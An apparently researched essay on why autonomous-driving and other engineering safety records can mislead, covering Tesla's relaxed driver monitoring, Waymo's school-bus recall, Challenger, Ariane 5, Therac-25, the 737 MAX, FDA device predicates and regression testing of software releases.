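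Musk went further at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025. He said the company would "look closely at the safety statistics" and expected to let people text and drive within a month or two. On 4 December a user asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed it, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). The day before Musk's reply, NHTSA had sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) as part of an investigation into whether FSD was breaking traffic laws.

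Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at IIHS, the insurers' research body, told Rogelberg that if drivers text, "all your safety assessments on the technology don't apply anymore". This is because Tesla's record measures the software and the driver together. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. If attentive drivers catch 99 per cent of these mistakes, the car crashes once every million miles. If texting drivers catch only 95 per cent, it crashes once every 200,000 miles, although the software hasn't changed.

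The same record could also come from far better software and much less attentive drivers. If the software makes a mistake every 500,000 miles and drivers catch half of them, there is still one crash per million miles. Removing the driver would double the crash rate in this case, but multiply it by 100 in the earlier one. To know which case applies, Tesla needs to count the mistakes that drivers corrected and estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. The crash rate alone can't justify any particular reduction in supervision.

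Teslarati, a website sympathetic to Tesla, says fewer warnings encourage drivers to keep using FSD instead of switching it off in frustration. This is a reasonable argument, because if a driver is going to look at a phone anyway, it may be better to have the software on. But whether fewer warnings are better overall depends on how many people would text regardless, and how many would start because Musk had told them it was all right. The crash statistics he promised to look at don't measure either number.

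Tesla's comparison with human drivers is also flawed. Musk and other executives have cited figures that supposedly show FSD to be up to ten times safer than people. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. It had also compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features. Reuters showed Tesla's method to 11 traffic-safety researchers, and ten called the result misleading marketing (Carrier Management, 2026). Two senators then asked NHTSA to examine the figures. In their letter, published on Senator Markey's website, they add that Tesla has reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes, so its count may leave out some of the worst crashes.

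Tesla loosened supervision again in the United States in 2026. Musk confirmed that version 14.3.3 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software prompts drivers to pay attention much less. Teslarati says the safety record gave the company the confidence to do this, but doesn't quote anyone at Tesla giving that as the reason for this release. The same update added a counter that rewards drivers for using FSD consistently, which might make some of them slower to take over.

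In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation into whether Teslas warn drivers early enough. It covered 3.2 million cars and examined nine crashes in which the software alerted drivers too late or not at all in fog, glare and similar conditions (Associated Press, *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026). Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. A driver who is reading a message when a late warning comes has even less time to respond. In a later letter, NHTSA listed 15 statements by Tesla and Musk, including Musk's post about texting, and asked whether each implied that the system could do more than it can (Electrek, 2026).

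In Europe, Tesla has tightened supervision. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a version of FSD that monitors drivers more strictly than the American one, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. In the autumn it approved an update that warns distracted drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Tesla could clearly build stricter monitoring when a regulator wanted it, so its less strict monitoring in America was not a technical necessity.

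Tesla has also promoted FSD to older people as a way to stay independent, and its advertising features a 93-year-old. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes a lawyer who notes that the people with most to gain from such a car are often the least able to supervise it. Drivers with slow reactions or poor eyesight catch a smaller share of the car's mistakes, as do drivers who are texting. A good average safety record across all Tesla drivers is therefore weak evidence that FSD is safe for a 93-year-old.

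### Pointing to the record without relying on it

Companies often mention a good record without saying what it is supposed to prove. In January 2026 Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The company was adding San Diego, Sacramento and other areas to its service, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) calls safety a hallmark of the service, and a footnote refers officials to the company's comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers.

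In the footnote, Waymo is careful to claim only that it makes roads safer "in the places where we currently operate", and it mentions that the comparison covers surface streets. The letter, however, is about new places and a vehicle that had not yet joined the paid driverless service in California, and the area the state had approved includes freeways. Elsewhere Waymo writes that experience has shown that its technology is "highly transferable", but it promises a thorough validation before driving without a human in any new area. If Waymo keeps that promise, the validation supports the expansion, and the footnote serves as reassurance.

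Waymo also cited its record when it announced a recall over cars that had passed stopped school buses. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said the company was "incredibly proud" of having 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, then accepted that its cars should do better around buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the school district in Austin wanted the cars kept off roads near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused because it believed a software update had already dealt with the problem. The pedestrian figure may be accurate, but it couldn't settle that disagreement, because encounters with school buses make up a tiny part of the driving it is based on.

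| Change or incident | Reason the company gave | Part the record played |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla reduces steering-wheel warnings (2023) and plans to allow texting (2025) | Better safety figures | Stated reason |
| Tesla relaxes warnings in version 14.3.3 (2026) | None that Teslarati quotes | Inferred, by a sympathetic website |
| Waymo makes its cars more assertive (2025) | Busy streets and the disruption that timid cars cause | Reassurance from a spokeswoman; a critic infers that it was a reason |
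| Waymo keeps driving near schools (2025) | A software update | Reassurance |
| Waymo adds the Ojai and new areas (2026) | Experience of moving to new places, with validation before each launch | Reassurance |

Musk's version is the easiest to argue with because he says what the statistics are meant to justify. A company that offers its record only as reassurance gives critics no explicit argument to refute, but the record may still make officials and the public less inclined to ask for better evidence.

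### The Space Shuttle's damaged seals

Engineers knew this pattern long before driverless cars. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and they were not supposed to burn at all. From the second flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that gas had eroded the rings, but the Shuttle came back safely each time and NASA kept flying. On 28 January 1986 a joint on *Challenger* failed and all seven people on board died.

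Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticized NASA's reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry its load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The crack means that the engineers have misunderstood something, and until they find out what, they have no reason to think that the next crack will stop at a third.

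NASA had counted these flights as successes because everyone came home. A driverless car company makes the same mistake if it looks only at crashes. When a car illegally passes a school bus and no child is there, the mile still counts as safe in the crash record, even though the car did something its designers meant to prevent. The comparison doesn't fit manoeuvres that engineers intended, such as a Waymo crossing a double line to get round a truck. The engineers may misjudge the risk of such a manoeuvre without having ignored a warning.

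In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA managers had mostly followed the safety rules when they accepted the damage, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and recorded their reasons. The Shuttle then flew safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and the next team treated that level of damage as normal. When somewhat worse damage turned up, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original requirement that there should be none. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

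In her account, each step looked like responsible engineering to the people taking it, which is more worrying than recklessness by managers. It also makes the problem harder to spot, because engineers do sometimes learn that a surprise is harmless, and a company that grounded its fleet after every surprise could never run a service. Feynman's bridge suggests a way to tell whether engineers have learned that a surprise is harmless or have merely got used to it. If they have learned it, they can explain what causes the damage and what keeps it from getting worse, rather than only pointing out that nothing has gone wrong so far.

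On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. The forecast was far colder than for any previous flight, and the worst leak of gas past a seal had happened on the coldest of those flights. The engineers had little data, though, and couldn't fully explain the leaks. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's own managers overruled it. Some of the engineers said afterwards that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

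## Failures that followed from trusting an earlier version's record

Before the *Challenger* accident, the Shuttle's engineers could see that the seals were burning. Engineers who reuse a system that has never gone wrong have no such warning, so they have to work out why the old version was safe and whether that reason still holds in the new one.

### Ariane 5: the same software on a faster rocket

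On 4 June 1996, Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than 40 seconds after its engines started. Its guidance units were almost the same as those that had worked well on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to a single number.

A software routine aligned the guidance unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. Ariane teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

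The routine calculated a figure called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software then converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the horizontal bias could not reach that limit while the routine was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster, so the number overflowed.

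The guidance computer treated the error as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then processed diagnostic data from the guidance computer as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed this fault, because none of them could have triggered it. For this fault, Ariane 4 flights therefore do not count toward n in the 3/n limit, which leaves n at zero.

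The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left out the other three to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that their values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The inquiry found no evidence that they had checked this reasoning against any flight path, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements. Nobody tested the unit on that flight path either. Engineers replaced the real guidance units with a simplified model in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

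According to the Lions report, the arguments for testing with a model instead of the real equipment were technically valid, but it was risky to assume that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. The report recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive. If a safety case had stated that horizontal bias stays below 32,767, the new flight path would have been an obvious reason to check that limit. A robotaxi company that moves unchanged software from city streets to freeways needs to look for the same kind of assumption.

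### Therac-25: removing the hardware that hid a fault

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The leading study is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software routines from the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, which also had hardware interlocks that physically prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous state. Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains that the older machines used software mainly for convenience, whereas on the Therac-25 the manufacturer removed many of the interlocks and relied on software instead.

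The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far more powerful electron beam at a metal target, and this beam had to be kept from hitting patients directly. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections made during that time. The patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose and later died. A few weeks later, the same thing happened to another patient in Tyler, who also died.

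The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use one kept blowing its fuses and tripping its circuit breakers. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, worked out that this happened when they edited the settings in a particular way. The software made the error, but the hardware cut off the beam before it could hurt anyone.

The Therac-20's record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks working together, just as Tesla's reflects the software and the driver. Anyone who counted overdoses would have found none and might have concluded that the software was safe. The blown fuses were evidence against this, but they looked like a nuisance. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out remaining software errors, on the grounds that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them.

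Fixing the editing error would not have made the Therac-25 safe, because the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different fault. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero every 256th time, and the software then skipped a safety check. After that accident, the manufacturer announced a hardware circuit that would stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, so it didn't depend on engineers finding every bug. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A backup controlled by software may no longer be independent.

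### The 737 MAX: a new aircraft on an old certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design by issuing a type certificate. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can usually have the certificate amended instead of applying for a new one.

The "changed product rule" governs changes to certified aircraft. According to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026), a change and the areas it affects must meet the latest safety requirements unless the change is not "significant", the change doesn't affect the area in question, or meeting those requirements would be impractical or add little to safety. In those cases, the manufacturer can use older requirements. The manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that engineers must check almost the whole design again. The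 U.S. Department of Transportation tightened the rule because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and making more changes to old ones.

Boeing's 737 MAX received an amended certificate in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts it as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft.

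Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, where the new aircraft might not otherwise have met the handling requirements. During flight tests, the company extended it to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable.

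In a later review of the design, the FAA (2021) identified two safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and it could reset and push the nose down repeatedly. A faulty sensor could therefore make pilots have to keep bringing the nose back up.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the best account of how this passed certification. The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that FAA staff had never doubted the MAX qualified as a derivative. The official guidance on when an aircraft needs a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the crew's role as "substantial".

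The rule also left the sensor out of the review, which covered "the change and areas affected by the change". Boeing had not changed the sensor, and MCAS didn't affect how it worked. But the sensor did affect MCAS, so a false reading that pilots could cope with on the previous 737 could now also move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that engineers examine areas that affect a change as well as areas affected by it.

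Boeing also carried over its assumptions about pilots. It assumed they would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by only about one degree. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would correct each before the next. Boeing had not formally checked whether its old assumptions about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor still held with MCAS, and the reviewers could find no studies that supported the official guidance on reaction times.

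Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. That version worked only at high speed.

### What the FAA did not know

Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing may have briefed them on it. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the technical staff could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted how the system was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Some of these documents were revised from those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them.

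Boeing also didn't update its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. It considered high speed the critical case, so it did no new safety analysis that the reviewers could find. References to MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board responsible for training couldn't judge what pilots needed to learn.

The FAA at first kept the approval of safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's group for this delegated work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have required a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS.

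In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The international reviewers thought the rule worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects. The reviewers' view explains the failure better, because an engineer could have checked each change to the MAX correctly and still missed the connection between an old sensor and a new function.

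### What has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can take over safety-critical functions without a command from the crew, which would include MCAS. It also tightened the requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots respond.

The FAA still approves new versions of the 737 by amendment. It issued an amended certificate for the MAX 7 in August 2026, after requiring changes to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 followed in October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it is the first commercial aircraft to be certified under all the Act's requirements. It has an improved angle-of-attack system, and airlines must update the existing MAX fleet by October 2029.

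Reform of the changed product rule itself has been slower. The Act directed the FAA to review the rule, and an advisory committee, the FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, sent its latest recommendations in its *Addendum to Final Report* in July 2026. The committee would define a "substantial" change as one that makes almost all the existing evidence of compliance unusable. It treats one of its examples, an aircraft with a new, heavier engine and a larger fan, as an amendment. Under that definition, a re-engined airliner like the MAX would probably not need a new certificate today. Preventing another MCAS therefore depends mostly on closer scrutiny of each amendment.

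### How small losses add up

Aviation authorities in other countries also want to limit how far a series of amendments can take an aircraft from its original design. Software can drift from its original design in the same way, and developers release new versions far more often.

Suppose a company's tests can't detect a 3 per cent increase in the crash rate. After twenty updates, the crash rate could be 81 per cent higher than in the first release (1.03²⁰ is about 1.81), even though each update passed a comparison with the release before it.

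An increase of 3 per cent is far too small to detect on the road. It would add about one injury crash to the 32 or so that the fleet has during each eight-week release. The company would need data from around 9,000 injury crashes on each release to distinguish the increase from chance with reasonable confidence, and that would take more than 40 years to collect.

Comparing the twentieth update with the original release is much easier. If every update had made things 3 per cent worse, the expected number of crashes would have risen from 32 to 58, and the company would usually notice. But twenty releases would take about three years, and the streets and the fleet might have changed by then. The company would get a cleaner comparison if it kept the original software and ran both versions through the same tests.

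The 81 per cent is a worst case, since many of the effects will cancel out if some updates help and others do harm. But the drift is more likely to go in one direction when a company has a steady reason to accept slightly more risk, such as faster journeys or lower staffing costs. Medical statisticians call a similar problem "biocreep". Trials show that each new drug is only slightly worse than the last, but the small losses add up until the newest drug may be little better than no treatment.

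The obvious remedy is a fixed point of comparison. In aviation, the proposed one is a "reference type design". The FAA would measure an aircraft's accumulated changes against it when deciding whether the aircraft needs a new certificate. The FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee doesn't generally favour the idea, but if the FAA adopts it, the committee wants manufacturers to be able to add new reference designs to an existing certificate.

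This could defeat the purpose, because a company that can keep moving the starting point can always make its latest change look small. The committee would therefore accept a new starting point only if the whole aircraft first complied with a single edition of the safety requirements. That is a reasonable safeguard, since the manufacturer would need evidence about the entire aircraft each time. A software company could similarly assess a release in full before adopting it as a new baseline.

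### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

American medical devices provide the best evidence on long chains of comparisons. A company can usually sell a new device of moderate risk if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Companies often don't have to test the new device on patients.

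*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates, or earlier devices used to justify clearance, of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. The paper found 95 predicates going back more than five decades, including 52 different cups or cup components. Some of the older hips had fallen out of use because too many patients needed them replaced. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one.

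This family tree shows how a company can combine features from many devices into a new device that nobody has tried. A new hip might have a cup like one predicate's and a ball like another's, but the two may wear badly against each other. A single case can't show how often this happens, and a long ancestry is not dangerous in itself if someone tests the final combination properly.

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators go through a stricter process. A company normally needs clinical evidence for the original device, but it can then ask the FDA to approve changes as supplements. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014), in *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, found that the FDA approved 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements from 1979 to 2012, with a median of 50 supplements per original. About 37 per cent of the supplements changed the device's design. The researchers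 also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category for significant changes, and only 15 included new data from patients.

Many of the other supplements covered matters such as manufacturing, so 50 supplements don't mean 50 new designs. The study shows that a patient may receive a device that differs in many ways from the one in the original clinical trial, but it didn't measure whether devices with more supplements failed more often.

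*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, called predicates. All 156 had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021, the most serious class, for problems that could cause serious injury or death. Of the 127 devices whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a recalled predicate as matched devices that had not had a Class I recall.

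Of the recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for newer devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

This is stronger evidence than the history of the hip's predecessors because it includes a comparison group. It doesn't prove that the newer devices' faults came from the earlier ones, since some kinds of device are harder to make safely and a recall can have many causes. A company may also base a device on a recalled one to correct its fault. The FDA would be wrong to reject every device based on a recalled one, but it has good reason to ask what caused the earlier recall and whether the new design removes that cause.

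Medical AI products can also be cleared by showing equivalence to an earlier device, called a predicate. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks*, studied products that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed from one generation to the next. Equivalence is hard to defend in such cases, because an older program's success at one task is weak evidence that a new program can do a different one.

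Recalls of AI devices are now common enough to study. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 products and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. More than 40 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were more common among products with no reported clinical validation. The study didn't test whether a long chain of predicates made a recall more likely. (Companies can also ask the FDA to approve planned changes to an AI device in advance.)

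### The reuse that nobody investigates

These cases can't show how often reuse goes wrong, because accident investigators study failures and not the times when an old guidance unit works on a new rocket. The Ariane 5 inquiry report noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures.

Aviation's overall record shows that amending an old certificate does not usually lead to disaster. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Many of those flights were on amended versions of older designs, including the 737 generation before the MAX.

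New designs also have faults, and a team that replaces proven software loses whatever its predecessors learned from years of using it. To find out whether reuse is more dangerous than starting again, researchers would need to follow both kinds of project and count successes as well as failures. The study of recalled predicates doesn't do this, because all its devices reached the market by comparison with older ones.

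Some accidents are better explained than others. The Ariane inquiry recovered the guidance units and reproduced the failure in a simulation, so its account is about as certain as such accounts can be. No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents, and Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that information about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software is incomplete. Researchers can explain how the overdoses happened much more confidently than they can explain why the company trusted the old code.

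## Regression testing, and what it misses

A company that wants to rely on an old release's record needs evidence that the new release is no worse. It gets that evidence mainly by repeating earlier tests, a practice programmers call regression testing. In a payroll program, a test might check that the software still deducts the right tax from a given salary. For a driverless car, each test is a traffic situation, and engineers may disagree about what the car should do.

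### How to compare two releases

Before replacing Release 8 with Release 9, a company might work through these steps:

1. Engineers build a library of scenarios. Some are recordings of crashes, near misses and ordinary driving. Others are situations that engineers invented because the fleet rarely meets them.
2. They run both releases through every scenario in a simulator, which feeds the software its surroundings and calculates where the car would go.
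3. They score each run. The car fails if it hits something, passes too close to someone or breaks a traffic law.
4. They review the scenarios in which the two releases behaved differently. If Release 9 brakes half a second later for a cyclist, someone has to find out why.
5. They apply a blocking rule that the company fixed in advance. It might reject any release that hits a pedestrian whom the old one avoided, but let a senior engineer accept one that parks further from the kerb.

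The simulation is difficult because the other drivers in a recording were reacting to what the car did at the time. If Release 9 brakes earlier than the car did that day, the recorded van behind it won't react and will drive through it. Engineers can replace the recorded van with a simulated one that reacts, but then the result depends on whether it reacts as a real van driver would.

The blocking rule is difficult too. A company that refused every regression would hardly ever release anything, including repairs.

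Waymo's reviewers check a new release's predicted crash rate for regressions and match changes in that rate to known engineering work, according to Favarò and colleagues. This is useful because an improvement that nobody can explain may come from luck or a fault in the simulator. Reviewers also receive a "hillclimbing report", a set of measurements that engineers can repeat often to see whether each change moved the car's performance in the intended direction. The report supplements the twelve formal criteria. Waymo doesn't publish which regressions would block a release.

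When Waymo compares its software with NIEON, the simulated attentive driver, it scores each group of scenarios as a whole. A release can therefore do worse in one cyclist scenario, better in another, and still get the same score.

### Eighty failures, forty of them new

Out of 10,000 stored scenarios, Release 8 fails 100 and Release 9 fails 80. A manager who sees only the totals will think Release 9 is better. The full comparison looks like this:

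| | Release 9 passes | Release 9 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Release 8 passes** | 9,860 | 40 |
| **Release 8 fails** | 60 | 40 |

Release 9 fixed 60 of the old failures but failed 40 scenarios that Release 8 had handled correctly. If the fixes stop the car from hesitating behind delivery vans and the regressions make it slow to detect pedestrians, the company's cars are more dangerous even though their test score has improved.

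Even if every scenario matters equally, the improvement is less certain than it looks. Only the 100 scenarios whose results changed provide evidence about which release is better, and of these, 60 improved and 40 got worse. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes two ways to measure what an update preserves. The first is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps. It is 99.6 per cent here, and a company that wanted to reassure people would quote it. The second is the share of the new version's failures that the old version also had, which is only 50 per cent.

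The same paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who argued that new mistakes can damage trust and overall performance even when a model becomes more accurate. People learn where a system is weak. A Tesla owner who knows that the software struggles at a certain junction will watch it closely there, but has no reason to be wary of a junction where it has always done well.

### Why retraining breaks things that worked

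Machine-learning researchers call this kind of regression a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of flips divided by the number of inputs tested. In the example, the rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4 per cent.

Retraining causes flips because it adjusts a model to reduce its average error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that this goal doesn't constrain what the model does with any particular input, so training can make one correct answer wrong while correcting two others. Chance also causes flips, because engineers usually start training from random numbers. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* reports that researchers found a significant number of flips even between models that differed only in those starting numbers. Retraining a model on exactly the same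 data can therefore still cause regressions.

The effect can be large. *MUSCLE* (2024) examined updates to language models, including a switch from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's model. On one multiple-choice test, accuracy rose only from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, yet about 10 per cent of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Slightly more flipped from wrong to right. The researchers saw more flips where the overall gain was smaller, which is a concern for driving software that improves in small steps. But these models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so the 10 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many flips to expect in a car.

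One way to reduce flips is to emphasize, during training, the examples that the old model got right. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, instead blended the weights of the old and new models. This reduced flips without losing the new model's gains in accuracy, and the blended model takes no more computation to run.

*MUSCLE* trains a small add-on that makes the new model more compatible with the old one. On the Llama test, the add-on cut the flip rate from about 10.3 to 6.1 per cent. On another test, of an update to Microsoft's Phi model, the rate rose slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. Flips remained in both cases, so a company that uses such methods still has to test for regressions.

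A new model can also pass a stored test yet be more fragile than the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training* describes cases in which the old model withstood a small, deliberate change to an input and the new one did not. An exact replay can't reveal this, so engineers also need to vary each scenario, for example by moving a cyclist half a metre or dimming the light.

### How many scenarios are enough

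Suppose the true failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 2. If engineers test each version on its own random sample of scenarios, the number they need for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the engineers an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 2,300. They would expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. To notice a rise from 1 per cent to 1.1, they would need about 163,000 scenarios per version.

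Replaying the same scenarios on both versions usually helps. With separate samples, one version may get more rainy roundabouts by chance, and engineers can't tell a worse driver from a harder test. With the same scenarios, only those whose result changed count as evidence, and the fewer of these there are, the easier it is to see a trend among them:

| How engineers test a rise from 1% to 2% | Scenarios needed |
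|---|---|
| Separate random samples | 2,300 per version |
| Same scenarios; the new version keeps all the old failures and adds others | 780 |
| Same scenarios; it fixes half the old failures | 1,570 |
| Same scenarios; it fixes them all and fails elsewhere | 2,350 |

Replay therefore saves the most work when an engineer has edited one function, and the least when a retrained network fails in quite different places from the old one. Each regression is also a particular scenario that an engineer can investigate, so replay is useful even if it finds only one.

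Random samples often miss rare situations. If a stopped school bus appears in one of every 10,000 scenarios from ordinary driving, a random sample of 2,300 will probably contain none. Engineers therefore build libraries of rare situations. The failure rate in such a library doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road, and the library includes only situations that the fleet has encountered or somebody has imagined.

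### The release of 20 August 2025

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding sign on its side) is extended, and must wait until the bus moves off. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the arm was still extended.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until the release of 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on past the stop arm.

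Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September, and its gradual rollout did not stop the defect. The first event that Waymo later traced to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a ticket.

On the same day, someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo coming out of a side street beside a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible from there. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The fleet was driving about two million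 miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been similar incidents already.

Waymo's engineers were already analysing a rise in such events and identified the behaviour that month. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

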